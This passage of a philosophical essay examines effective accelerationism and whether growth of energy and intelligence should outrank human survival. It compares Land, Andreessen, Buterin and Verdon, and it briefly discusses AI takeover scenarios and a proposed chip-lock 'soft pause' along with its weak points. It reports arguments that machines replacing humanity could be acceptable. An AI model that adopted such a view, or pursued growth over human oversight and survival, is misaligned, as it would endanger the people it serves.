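Moore accepted that evolution might have been progress on the whole, but he added that this would itself be a moral judgement, which someone has to reach by examining the changes and deciding which were improvements. E/acc has a defensible version of the claim. Rising energy use has gone together with longer lives, less hunger and lighter work, which is a good reason to want more of it. But these are benefits to people, so they can't justify a future without people.

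He also doubted that evolution was a law of nature like gravity. It happened because of particular conditions, and under other conditions, he wrote, the same laws would let us infer "not the development, but the extinction of man". The growth of civilizations is also temporary if the universe ends with almost no free energy left. Anyone who wants to follow the universe's direction therefore has to explain why we should follow it only while civilizations are growing.

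### Hume's gap between "is" and "ought"

Moore's complaint resembles one that the Scottish philosopher David Hume had published in 1740. In Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*, Book III, Part I, he observed that moralists begin with statements about what is the case and then slip into statements about what ought to be. He asked them to explain the step. With the missing premise written in, the e/acc argument would run:

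1. Nature tends towards the growth of energy use and intelligence.
2. People ought to promote whatever nature tends towards.
3. So people ought to promote the growth of energy use and intelligence.

The argument is now valid, but its second line is hard to believe. In a comment under *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a reader imagines a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines, saying it is the will of the universe for the nitrogen and phosphorus in her body to pass to younger organisms. Even if his science is accurate, she still has good reason to seek treatment from another doctor.

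An accelerationist would object that she means the growth of life and mind, and that cancer works against it. That growth is a sensible thing to care about, but she is now choosing among nature's tendencies by asking which are good, so she must already have a standard that she didn't get from nature.

Hume also objected to rules about following nature. If "natural" means "not miraculous", then everything people do is natural. An engineer who builds a data centre and a regulator who shuts it down both obey the laws of thermodynamics. If it means "usual", then heroic virtue is as unnatural as the worst savagery, because both are rare.

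Hume describes an oak that drops a seed, which grows into a sapling that eventually outgrows and destroys its parent. The sapling stands in the same relation to the oak as a murderer does to the father he kills, yet nobody blames the sapling. Hume took this to show that right and wrong don't consist in such relations. Likewise, if machines displaced the people who made them, that fact alone would not make the outcome good or bad. Critics of e/acc therefore can't rely on nature to settle the question any more than its supporters can, and have to explain what would be lost.

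Some philosophers think that facts about what is the case can imply what ought to be done. John Searle argued in 1964 that if Jones says he promises to pay Smith five dollars, it follows that, other things being equal, Jones ought to pay. Even if Searle was right, his argument depends on the human practice of promising, in which saying the words creates an obligation, and thermodynamics contains nothing comparable. Someone could still hold that growth is simply good, as other people hold that happiness or knowledge is good, but then the physics does not support the claim.

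### If growth is inevitable

According to a critic in the forum discussion *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, some accelerationists answer the charge of fallacy with an argument about power, that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. Victorian readers had the same worry about Huxley. Leslie Stephen, in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence* (1893), feared that in a contest between humanity and the cosmos, "the microcosm may get the worst of it".

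Land treats nature's power as a sort of law and personifies it as Gnon, a reversed acronym of "Nature or Nature's God". Palladium quotes his summary of its commands: "The penalty for stupidity is death." But a penalty shows only that disobedience is dangerous. A dictator's power to jail his critics may give them a good reason to keep quiet, but it doesn't make him right.

Anyone who calls growth inevitable has the same problem as Land and swarthy, which is that an inevitable outcome needs no supporters. The German legal philosopher Rudolf Stammler teased Marxists about this in the 1890s by saying that nobody founds a party to bring about an eclipse of the moon. If the outcome depends on what people do, physics alone doesn't determine it, and people need a reason to want it.

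The ancient Stoics faced a similar puzzle about why someone fated to recover from an illness should call a doctor. Chrysippus answered that the person may be fated to recover by calling one. In the same way, growth might be inevitable because enough people will always work for it. This explains how an inevitable outcome could still need supporters, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to become one. Opponents of acceleration are also part of the universe and help bring about whatever happens.

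A more modest accelerationist might say that the outcome is certain but its timing is not. They would then need a separate argument for reaching it sooner. Certainty alone isn't enough, since hardly anyone treats the certainty of death as a reason to hasten it.

Tivy thinks people appeal to inevitability mainly to demoralize their opponents. He points out that it could just as well have the opposite effect, because if the gods have a plan you can't change, it may not be your problem, and you can get on with living a good life.

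### Would other values die out?

A better argument from nature to values starts from competition rather than the will of the universe. Groups that try to grow will eventually outnumber groups that don't, so the far future will belong to people, or machines, whose values favour growth. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required all its members to be celibate, had several thousand members in America in the mid-nineteenth century and have only two or three now. Small differences in growth rates also add up. Suppose two civilizations start out the same size, but one grows at 2% a year and the other at 1.8% because it spends slightly more on things it enjoys. After 1,000 years, the first will be seven times as large.

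But survival isn't a test of whether a value is right. We can't judge whether the Shakers were wise about how to live by counting how many there are. The race also can't go on forever. If energy use grew 2% a year, humanity would need the sun's entire output in about 1,550 years, and after that it could expand only as fast as it could reach other stars. A civilization that had secured its territory could then use its energy for whatever it valued, unless its rivals were still strong enough to take that territory.

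Selection also doesn't clearly favour the values that e/acc promotes. Tivy argues that life works by dividing itself into small units that look after their own interests, and that people who work to advance intelligence in general will lose to people who don't. A firm that gave away its profits to speed up civilization would fall behind one that reinvested them. Someone who cares about people can also pursue growth as hard as anyone else to protect them, just as the paper-clip machine could pursue intelligence to make more paper clips.

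The argument is still a serious warning to people who value something besides growth. They need enough wealth and power to defend what they value, and sometimes they need rules that stop competition from destroying it. A Victorian mill owner who stopped employing children might have lost business to rivals who still employed them, but he could afford to stop once the law applied to all of them.

### Growth as a stand-in for experience

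Accelerationists can also say that growth matters because it allows more conscious experience. Every mind we know of needs energy, and a human brain uses about 20 watts. A civilization with more energy can support more minds, and perhaps minds with much richer experiences. On this view, a universe of machines that feel nothing would be a failure, however much energy it used.

This is a much more attractive theory of value, but energy use is a poor measure of experience. The world's human brains together use about 1.6 × 10¹¹ watts, less than 1% of humanity's energy supply. Since 1800 that supply has grown roughly thirtyfold, while the population has grown only eightfold. Much of the extra energy has gone into heating, transport and industry, which can make lives better without adding any minds. If people maximized energy use, it could become entirely unrelated to the amount of experience.

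Moore found a similar confusion in Spencer. In a later chapter, Spencer wrote that life is good if it brings "a surplus of agreeable feeling", and he seemed to think this was enough to make more life better than less. Moore replied that a small amount of intensely happy life could contain more pleasure than the largest possible amount of life that was only just worth living. Someone who cares only about pleasure should then prefer less life, so anyone who still prefers more must care about something else too. Accelerationists can test what they value in the same way, by imagining a future with less energy but more experience.

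A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *What's the deal with Effective Accelerationism (e/acc)* imagines a hard-core accelerationist replying that increasing entropy may have been the universe's true goal all along, and that humans went astray when they developed desires for love, friendship and survival. This reply is consistent, but it drops the appeal to experience and again treats nature's direction as a command. Anyone who values experience has a strong reason to find out whether machines are conscious before leaving the universe to them, and that may mean going more slowly.

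### Is it parochial to care about humans?

Land once called Tivy a "monkey socialist" for saying that the economic system should keep serving human purposes. There is a serious argument behind the joke. Moral progress has often meant realizing that some difference between people, such as skin colour, doesn't matter. If a visitor from another planet could suffer, love and make plans, it would be wrong to kill her, even if her body were made of silicon. Evolution would also have given us a preference for our own kind whether or not that preference was justified, so its strength is weak evidence that it is justified.

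This use of evolution avoids the fallacy that Moore attacked, because it casts doubt on a belief by explaining where the belief came from. Nuccetelli notes in *Moral Knowledge* that evolutionary theorists can now claim their challenge to ethics doesn't infer what people ought to do from the course of evolution.

But the same doubt applies equally to valuing the growth of intelligence, because evolution also gave us ambition, curiosity and admiration for cleverness. Ranking the universe by intelligence may also be self-serving, since it is the ability in which humans beat every other animal.

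Widening moral concern has also usually meant adding to those who count. People who came to see that foreigners matter as much as their neighbours did not conclude that foreigners should replace their neighbours. The argument from widening moral concern works against anyone who thinks only biological minds can matter, but not against someone who wants the people now alive to go on living because they want to live, have plans and love one another.

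### Would markets keep people alive?

Some accelerationists expect that nobody will ever have to choose between growth and people, because people are too valuable for markets to destroy. The strongest version of this argument draws on the economist David Ricardo, who showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything.

Suppose a machine can produce 1,000 units of research or 100 units of nursing in an hour, while a person can produce one unit of either. A machine gives up 10 units of research for every unit of nursing, and a person gives up only one. So it makes sense for machines to do research and people to nurse, and people still have work. But if machines are plentiful and rent for a dollar an hour, a person's nursing is worth at most a cent an hour, because a dollar buys 100 times as much nursing from a machine. Ricardo's argument implies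 that people will have something to sell, but they may not be able to live on what they earn.

Something similar happened to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull ploughs, but on most farms their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

Unlike horses, people own property, vote and can change the law. These protections are strong, but they depend on courts and governments, and markets would work just as well for other owners. Tivy agrees with Land that people's places as workers, owners and customers are not secure. Markets can keep people safe only if people hold on to their property and political power, which is a good reason not to let AI erode either.

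### Two futures compared

Comparing two futures shows what each kind of accelerationist values. In one, machines spread through the solar system and use a million times as much energy as humanity does today, but they feel nothing and no people are left. In the other, ten billion people live long, healthy and interesting lives on twice today's energy. The machine future rates 1.33 on the Kardashev scale and the human future 0.76.

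Someone who wants to maximize energy use must choose the machine future. She would even give up the human future for a 1-in-400,000 chance of the machine one, with nothing if she lost, because the gamble has the higher expected energy use. Someone who wants as much conscious experience as possible chooses the human future, and so does a humanist, who values growth for what it does for human beings.

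The last two disagree only if the machines are conscious. The table adds that case. It assumes the machines are far more intelligent than people and, if conscious, have far more experience in total.

| What the person wants most | Unconscious machines or people? | Conscious machines or people? |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use | Machines | Machines |
| Intelligence, conscious or not | Machines | Machines |
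| Conscious experience | People | Machines |
| Human flourishing | People | People |

E/acc supporters who value energy or intelligence for its own sake therefore need the priority claim, because they choose growth even when it benefits no one. Choosing the unconscious machines isn't quite absurd, since Moore held elsewhere in *Principia Ethica* that a beautiful world would be better than a heap of filth even if nobody could ever see either. But anyone who prefers the machines to ten billion happy people has to think that unseen complexity outweighs everything in those people's lives.

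The version that values experience doesn't need the priority claim, because it ranks experience above human survival and treats growth only as a means. It would still allow human extinction if the machines felt enough, which the humanist version never allows. Jezos and bayeslord's dismissal of "zombie" intelligence suggests that they would choose people over unconscious machines, but nothing in the *Notes* suggests that they would do so if the machines were conscious.

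The two futures could also coexist. The ten billion people would use only one part in 500,000 of the energy that the machines use, so a machine civilization could keep humanity alive and still have almost all of its energy. Only someone who thought human survival had no value in itself would object to using so little energy on it.

### How total utilitarianism differs

Total utilitarians, who rank outcomes by adding up everyone's welfare, can also choose conscious machines over people. Ten billion people with a welfare of 80 each have a total of 800 billion. Ten trillion machine minds whose lives are barely worth living, with a welfare of 1 each, have a total of 10 trillion, so the theory ranks their future higher. Many philosophers take results like this as a reason to reject the theory.

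Still, a total utilitarian would have different grounds for replacing humans with machines. If the machines were slightly miserable, with a welfare of −1 each, a total utilitarian would think their future worse than an empty universe. Someone who counted only energy, or only the amount of experience, would think it just as good as if the machines were happy. A total utilitarian also counts the suffering and lost years of the people who die as bad, though a large enough gain elsewhere could outweigh them.

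Total utilitarianism doesn't favour haste either. Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on this theory, cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years in settling space. Stars will burn for much longer than that, so such a delay loses only a small part of what the future could hold, while a catastrophe could lose nearly all of it. A utilitarian who hopes for a vast civilization of machines therefore has good reason to wait until someone can tell whether those machines would be happy.

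## How techno-optimism differs, from the 2023 manifesto onward

During 2023, investors and company founders began adding "e/acc" to their names and profiles on Twitter. The New Atlantis lists several people the movement attracted, including the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, and the science investor Jim O'Neill. Many of the technologists who took an interest did not work on AI.

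Accelerationists were reacting mainly to other technologists. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop developing systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Over a thousand people signed it at first, including AI researchers. In May the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement warning of a "risk of extinction from AI". Accelerationists found it strange and depressing that engineers were so afraid of their own work, especially after outsiders had spent years blaming the industry for rising rents, the 2016 election and much else.

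Adding the e/acc tag showed solidarity with people who build things and didn't require an opinion about entropy. In an informal Twitter poll, e/acc supporters split about evenly between left and right. Bayeslord complained about tweets claiming that e/acc opposed work on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people want. Someone could add the tag just because they disliked the proposed pause, so it is very weak evidence that they think growing intelligence matters more than human survival.

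### Andreessen's manifesto

Andreessen co-founded the web browser company Netscape and later the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published on 16 October 2023, gave new users of the techno-optimist label a text of their own. It consists mostly of short statements beginning "We believe", and Current Affairs' *‘Techno-Optimism’ is Not Something You Should Believe In* (2023) calls it more a religious catechism than a manifesto.

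Andreessen takes much from Land and from e/acc. He credits Land with the term "techno-capital machine", describes the market as a form of intelligence, and defines accelerationism as deliberately propelling technology so that the upward spiral of techno-capital "continues forever". He wants to put intelligence and energy in a feedback loop and "drive them both to infinity". He ends with a list of "patron saints" whose work he recommends in place of footnotes. The list includes Jezos, bayeslord, Land and Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian Futurist whose 1909 manifesto Andreessen paraphrases.

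Land saw people as capital's temporary hosts, but Andreessen writes that the techno-capital machine "may be the most pro-human thing there is" and adds, "It serves us." He also writes that people will always be the masters of technology. Even the passage he adapts from Marinetti, about a violent assault on the unknown, ends with the unknown bowing "before man". He makes no argument from thermodynamics.

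Nearly all of Marc Andreessen's reasons for wanting growth concern what it does for people. He argues that technology lowers prices, raises wages and cures diseases. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create and the rest goes to everyone else. He wants more energy because it can support more people and better lives. He opposes slowing AI because AI could prevent deaths, and he calls letting those deaths happen "a form of murder".

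Andreessen gives reasons to want growth for the sake of something else, even in lines that sound as if growth were the goal. He writes that societies, "like sharks, grow or die", and explains that stagnation leads to infighting and collapse. He also believes that "everything good is downstream of growth", which would make growth the means by which people get good things.

His remarks on population are harder to interpret. Following the economist Julian Simon, he calls people "the ultimate resource", because more people have more ideas and so produce more technology. If that were the only reason people mattered, machines with better ideas could replace them. But he also calls a much larger population the "ultimate payoff" of abundance, and hopes for 50 billion people or more. Elsewhere he says the aim is *eudaimonia*, or flourishing through excellence. Read as a whole, the manifesto presents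 growth as a means to human flourishing, so it makes the value claim in its humanist form but does not make the priority claim.

The manifesto sets no point at which more energy would stop serving people. Andreessen wants to raise everyone to the energy use of rich countries and then multiply it by 1,000. Americans use an average of about 9 kilowatts each. If all 8.2 billion people used 9,000 kilowatts each, they would use about 7 × 10¹⁶ watts, or 1.09 on the Kardashev scale. That is more than half as much power as the Earth absorbs from the sun, and nearly all of it would end up as heat. Generating it with nuclear reactors on the ground, his preferred source, would warm the planet by more than 30°C. Someone who wants energy for people's sake would stop long before then, or move the reactors into space. The factor of 1,000 is probably rhetorical, but it shows that a humanist needs to set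 a limit somewhere.

Andreessen doesn't discuss limits because he expects no conflict between growth and people. He relies on Ricardo's argument about trade to promise high employment, but that argument doesn't guarantee a living wage. He dismisses "existential risk" as one of several names for a sixty-year campaign of demoralization, without answering any argument that the risk is real. He also quotes the physicist David Deutsch's view that the future is open and that people are responsible for it. That view is a good reason to work for progress, but it undermines Andreessen's confidence that the spiral "never ends".

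The economics writer Noah Smith, in *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, endorsed Marc Andreessen's manifesto as an antidote to the gloomy 2010s but preferred his own definition of techno-optimism. Andreessen describes his philosophy as material rather than political and says he is no utopian. Meyer (2023) rejects both claims in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Meyer is plainly right about politics, at least, since Andreessen's list of enemies includes socialism, central planning and the precautionary principle.

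### Buterin's reply

Vitalik Buterin, who founded the blockchain network Ethereum, replied six weeks later in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He agreed that technology has made life vastly better and that delaying progress by even ten years would do enormous harm. But he argued that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that maximizing profit will not automatically lead in the right direction.

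Buterin's examples in *My techno-optimism* come from the environment. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it. Solar panels became cheap because decades of concern about the climate led companies and governments to fund research. He credits deliberate, coordinated action instead of an "inexorable 'techno-capital machine'". Andreessen could fairly answer that private firms made the panels and kept cutting their cost. But those firms had a market to compete for partly because governments had created one.

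In all these cases, people had years to notice the damage and repair it. Buterin thinks people may not have that time with AI, because it is a new kind of mind that could overtake ours. He cites a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers put the chance that AI will kill everyone at 5–10% on average.

Buterin also doubts that survival would be enough. When he asked people to name a fictional future with superintelligent AI that they would like to live in, most chose Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which people live comfortably for centuries while machines make every important decision. He thinks the humans in those novels are pets. In *Star Trek*, people still give the orders, but he expects this to break down because civilizations that let machines decide would outperform those that didn't. Andreessen also fears a comfortable captivity, but only under other humans. He says a universal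 basic income would turn people into "zoo animals" farmed by the state.

Buterin calls his alternative d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. He wants people to speed up technologies that make defending easier than attacking. His model is Switzerland, whose mountains helped it keep a loose, democratic government without a powerful ruler to defend it. Clean indoor air and rapid vaccines could similarly protect people from pandemics with less need for lockdowns or mandates. He also includes secure computers, and tools such as Twitter's Community Notes, which displays corrections that users from across the political spectrum find helpful.

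Buterin admits that defensive and offensive technologies are often hard to tell apart. Knowledge that helps a laboratory design a vaccine within days might also help someone design a virus. His principle is still useful for deciding what to fund first, because some technologies, such as air filters, are very hard to turn into weapons.

He proposes reaching superintelligence by joining people and machines more closely, first with better tools, then with brain-computer interfaces and perhaps eventually by uploading minds. He doesn't mind leaving biology behind, as long as humans keep control over their own future. He calls humanity "the brightest star" because humans are the only things we know of that sometimes earnestly try to be good.

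Buterin's argument about *Star Trek* is also a problem for his plan to merge humans with machines. If the human part of a merged mind is slower than the machine part, a rival could gain an advantage by leaving the human part out. He would have to show that merged minds can keep up, or that people can stop such rivals from taking over.

The essay pleased both sides. Rob Wiblin, interviewing Buterin for 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with roots in effective altruism, said it might be the only thing that Andreessen and a Twitter account devoted to AI danger had both shared with approval. Buterin presented d/acc as a more selective kind of e/acc and also as a new name for an idea from effective altruism. He had said little about what he would forbid, which made the essay easier for both sides to like.

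### When Buterin would slow down

AI safety researchers argued to Vitalik Buterin that if human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three, building good things would not be enough, and someone would also have to slow down the dangerous ones. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) called this the most compelling criticism he had received and gave two answers.

He would start with legal liability. People harmed by an AI system could sue those who used it, and perhaps also the companies that built it or offered it as a service. More unusually, he suggests that if an AI hacks equipment and uses it to help cause a catastrophe, the equipment's owners should be liable, which would give everyone a reason to secure their computers. Under liability rules, lawmakers don't need to guess which technology will be dangerous. A 2024 California bill instead targeted models that cost over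 $100 million to train, and soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained an excellent one for about $6 million.

If Buterin became convinced that liability wasn't enough, he would want the world to be able to impose a "soft pause", cutting its available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips could contain a lock that let them run only if three major international bodies all signed a permission each week. The signatures would apply to every chip or none, so no one could switch off a competitor and keep their own machines running. He would use the pause if nearly superintelligent AI began doing things that risked catastrophic damage.

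This seems to conflict with his distrust of central power, since any one of the three bodies could stop most of the world's AI. The bodies could only stop it, though, and would gain no AI of their own. Armed forces are a bigger problem, because the lock would do little if their chips didn't have it. Buterin thinks they are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe and that governments usually exempt them from safety rules.

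Buterin later applied the same concern to new products. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* reports that in February 2026, responding to the developer of an autonomous AI agent, he objected to "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AIs. In May, *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discussed "sanctuary technology", systems that keep people safe without taking away their freedom.

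### Four positions compared

| | What should people maximize? | Why do humans matter? | Would growth without humans be a success? | What evidence would justify slowing down? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | The self-improvement of intelligence through capital | As its temporary hosts | Yes | None; he thinks nobody can control the process |
| The 2022 e/acc texts | Captured energy, intelligence and the spread of consciousness | As one form of conscious intelligence among many | Apparently yes, if the successors are conscious | They name none |
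| Andreessen | Material abundance, through intelligence and energy | As the people who benefit, and as the source of new ideas | No, by implication | He names none |
| Buterin | Human flourishing and freedom, through well-chosen technology | As the only beings known to try to be good | No, though uploaded humans would count | Signs that near-superintelligent AI is risking catastrophe |

Andreessen agrees with Buterin about who should benefit from growth, but on the last question he is closer to Land and Jezos. An answer could follow from his own premises. If delaying AI is wrong because it causes deaths, then deploying a system that will probably cause more deaths than it prevents is wrong for the same reason.

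### Accelerationism as deregulation

After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, accelerationism mostly came to mean deregulation. Mark Pincus, who founded the games company Zynga, named effective accelerationism when commenting on the result. Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, welcomed the prospect of less red tape, and venture capitalists hoped the new administration would make it easier to buy and sell companies. RealClearBooks' *Superhuman Fantasies* now summarizes e/acc as the belief that faster technological progress is the best way to solve most cultural problems, so governments should deregulate AI, nuclear power and nanotechnology.

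Officials made the same case without using the label or appealing to the will of the universe. In January 2025 Trump revoked Joe Biden's main order on AI safety and replaced it with one whose stated aims were "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". The next month, Vice-President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and he promised that AI would make workers more productive.

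The argument from national rivalry differs from the argument from human flourishing because it concerns which country gets ahead. Two countries might both prefer to go more slowly and still race because neither trusts the other. Buterin asked in 2023 whether supporting e/acc meant betting everything on America's present and future good character. Competition gives a country reason not to stop alone, but also reason to seek an agreement.

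Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has published the text of a 2026 statement whose signatories include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. They say that AI "could help create a dramatically better future", but that society may need "the option to buy time" by slowing down, and that competition makes it hard for any company or country to do so alone.

The two sides may also disagree less about speed than their slogans suggest. Zvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, writes that opponents of that year's Pacing the Frontier letter want progress that is extremely fast by historical standards, and that most of its signatories want at least as much. The signatories fear a much more sudden acceleration that nobody could stop. If he is right, the dispute is largely about how likely that acceleration is and who should decide when to slow down. Neither side has to think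 that growth matters more than people.

Supporters of e/acc still argue from physics, but they now present those arguments alongside more ordinary ones. Andreessen and Ellis (2025), in *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*, discuss e/acc's roots in thermodynamics and then compare fears of AI with earlier fears of nuclear power. When Verdon debated Buterin in March 2026, the programme notes for a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026) defined e/acc as "go faster, progress is the only path forward". Land, Verdon and Andreessen could all accept that definition because it leaves out what progress is for. Verdon and Buterin still spent a good part of the debate on thermodynamics and entropy.

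### Whether the difference is only presentation

A sceptic might say that Andreessen shares Jezos's and Land's beliefs and has left out the frightening parts. He praises both men in a document about helping humanity. An investor who needs customers, staff and friendly politicians also has good reasons not to say that he has no allegiance to biological life. His firm has kept up its interest in Land, and Dell, Boyle and colleagues (2025) discussed Land's ideas on one of its programmes, in *Monitoring the Situation #3*. The Spectator's *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’* points out that Andreessen, who calls Land a patron saint, is also an official adviser to the White House.

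Andreessen wants freer markets, as Land did, but for a different reason. Land expected them to sweep human purposes aside, while Andreessen expects them to serve those purposes.

Andreessen doesn't agree with everyone on his list of patron saints, and they disagree with one another. The list includes Bertrand Russell, a socialist who in 1955 drafted a warning that nuclear weapons might put an end to the human race. Andreessen counts both socialism and talk of existential risk among his enemies. Land's place on the list therefore doesn't show that Andreessen believes in human obsolescence.

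Today's policies rarely force a choice between growth and human safety. Someone who wants machines to replace us and someone who wants cheaper medicine can both invest in the same AI company, so the investment doesn't show which outcome they want. The manifesto's wording is better evidence, though it isn't conclusive, because a person can call a machine "pro-human" without meaning it.

Buterin's soft pause comes closer to forcing a choice between growth and human survival. People who want growth for humanity's sake have a reason to want the option of an emergency pause, provided it does little harm and is hard to abuse. They might still refuse it because they fear tyranny, as bayeslord does, or because they think the danger is tiny. But if someone were sure that the danger was real and that nobody would abuse the pause, and still refused it, they would be putting growth first.

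The values of people speeding up AI matter while they can still change course, though good intentions would make no difference to the victims if AI did kill everyone. Proof that a system was about to kill people would give Andreessen, on his own principles, an overwhelming reason to stop it, but would give Land none.

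## What leading accelerationists say about human survival, 2022 to 2026

Guillaume Verdon's position is less clear than Andreessen's or Land's. In the *Notes*, he and bayeslord never wrote which should take priority if growth and human survival conflict, and as Beff Jezos he mixed philosophy with jokes and insults. His harshest critics believe he would accept human extinction as a good outcome, while his defenders believe he expects people to flourish.

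### Verdon under his own name

On 1 December 2023 Forbes revealed that Verdon was Beff Jezos, after its reporters compared his voice in recorded talks with Jezos's voice in online conversations. By then Verdon had left Google and founded Extropic, which designs AI hardware based on thermodynamics. The reporters contacted his investors before publishing, and he decided to confirm the story himself. Even people who thought his ideas were dangerous condemned Forbes for exposing him.

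Later that month he defended e/acc in a long interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. In the published *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he says he opened the anonymous account to try out ideas without having to answer for every word, and found that he could think more freely. Some of Jezos's posts may therefore have been experiments and not settled views. The *Notes* are harder to excuse in this way, since he described them to Fridman as the movement's manifesto and repeated their physics almost unchanged. He compared life to a fire that seeks out free energy and has to grow. A fire can keep growing after it has destroyed the place where it started, so the comparison leaves open what happens to any particular living thing.

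Elsewhere in the interview, Verdon sounded friendlier to people and gave two reasons to want growth for the sake of those who live through it. He said he had given up looking for a few equations that describe the whole universe because he came to believe that "augmenting ourselves with machines" was the way forward. He also argued that people cooperate more when their civilization is growing, because in a shrinking one they have to fight over what is left.

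Verdon was less attached to humans when Fridman asked whether anonymous accounts run by AI might flood public debate. He replied that AI systems would eventually make good points about how to run civilization and that people should hear them out. "Why should we restrict free speech to biological intelligences only?" he asked. This fits the *Notes*, which profess no particular allegiance to biology. But listening to AI systems falls well short of letting them govern, let alone replace humans.

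Verdon told Fridman that the laws of physics make the future "better and grander statistically". He also called pessimism "hyperstitious", meaning that people who believe in a bad future make it more likely. The word comes from Land's old research group at Warwick. Some beliefs do work like this. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. But confidence can't hold up a badly designed bridge. Whether optimism makes AI safer depends on whether the danger comes mostly from people's morale or from the AI systems themselves.

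The theory also makes Verdon's own forecasts hard to interpret. Someone who thinks gloomy predictions cause disasters has a reason to sound cheerful whatever he privately expects. Verdon's public confidence that people will do well is therefore weaker evidence of what he believes than it would be if he didn't hold this theory. It also doesn't show what he would want if the forecast were wrong.

### Two readings of Verdon

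A few days after the Forbes article, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz said he was confident that Verdon supported actions Verdon expected to kill everyone, and that Verdon thought this would be good. Mowshowitz added that most people who use the e/acc label don't agree with Verdon about this.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, wrote that he could debate Verdon in theory but didn't see what they would debate, because they seemed to agree about which actions lead to which outcomes. He said they differed only in that he thought the outcome terrible and Verdon thought it good.

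The passages in the *Notes* about forks in evolution and human-centred views of intelligence support this reading, but neither is a prediction that machines will kill people. Yudkowsky was probably also wrong to think that he and Verdon agree on the facts. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could easily fill the universe with things of no value to anyone, as the paper-clip machine would. Verdon and bayeslord wrote that unconscious intelligences would lose out to conscious ones. If Verdon believed that, he did not expect the future Yudkowsky feared, so it makes little sense to accuse him of welcoming it.

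Verdon's defenders start from that difference. One of them, the commenter who attributed the whole disagreement to trust in markets, described e/acc as a belief in alignment by default, which means that AI will turn out well without any special effort to control it. The commenter conceded that if an asteroid killed every human, e/acc's followers would be glad that AI survived. That is not very sinister, since many people who love humanity would also rather leave behind a universe with happy machines in it than an empty one. The difficult case is one in which the AI itself kills everyone.

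To test for this, Yudkowsky wrote a statement that an optimist about AI could make. The speaker predicts that AIs of almost any design will care about other minds for their own sake, and will raise humans to their own level, but only those who ask. The speaker also says he would back off if convinced that the prediction was false.

The promise to back off matters most. Verdon has offered something like the forecast, and his defenders have added to it. But the *Notes* contain no such promise, and Verdon's appeal to physics makes one unlikely, since someone who thinks the universe favours growth will not easily conclude that growth has gone wrong. The hopeful reading is therefore a better account of what he expects, but it doesn't rebut the charge that he would go ahead anyway, which only Verdon could do.

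Verdon was reluctant to argue the point with some of his critics. By Mowshowitz's account, he had already withdrawn from a debate with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered to hold an unmoderated, live-streamed debate, Verdon refused and accused Patel of wanting to promote worthless cryptocurrencies. Remarks made in quarrels like this are poor evidence of a person's considered ethical views.

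In early 2024 Verdon debated Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, on the programme *Machine Learning Street Talk*. Leahy pressed him on whether some technologies are too dangerous to release freely. Verdon stressed growth, adaptability and the danger of giving too much control to central institutions. His answer was about who should make the decision, and it could come from someone who wanted machines to replace people or from someone who wanted to protect people from a tyrannical government.

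### Whether his position has moved

Verdon's emphasis has changed since 2022. In the *Notes* he looked forward to moving consciousness out of biological materials. By the end of 2023 he was talking more about people improving themselves with machines and about the damage that despair does to the young. When he debated Buterin in March 2026, the programme notes described e/acc simply as a belief in going faster. The later version is much easier to like, but it doesn't contradict the earlier one, since a person can want better tools for people now and still not mind whether there are any people in a thousand years.

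In July 2026 Verdon and roon, an OpenAI employee who posts under that name, argued over whether e/acc ends in a "machine god". It shouldn't on e/acc's own principles, because a single superintelligence that made every decision would be the most extreme form of the central control that Verdon and bayeslord reject. They would have reason to oppose such a machine even if it were conscious and kind.

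The argument for competition is an objection to a machine god, and it doesn't depend on humans surviving. Ten thousand rival machine companies trading across the solar system would have plenty of variety and no god, whether or not humans lived among them. Competition might also end by itself if one system got far enough ahead of the others, so e/acc's followers could produce a machine god without wanting one.

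There is less reason to attribute the priority claim to Bayeslord than to Verdon. Bayeslord signed the sentence about biology, but the *Notes* give Jezos, not him, as the example of a post-humanist. In 2023 he complained about people who claimed that e/acc was against alignment, and his most serious recorded fear was of a world government that nobody could escape. These concerns suggest that he cares what happens to people, but they don't show which he would choose if he had to give up either people or growth.

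Land's theory is a problem for anyone who defends e/acc by arguing that markets will protect people. Land expects competition to eliminate the humans that capital now depends on, because firms that keep paying people will lose to firms that don't. Verdon expects the same competition to favour conscious life. They can't both be right, and Land's argument has the advantage of explaining how the result would come about.

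### Musk and the biological bootloader

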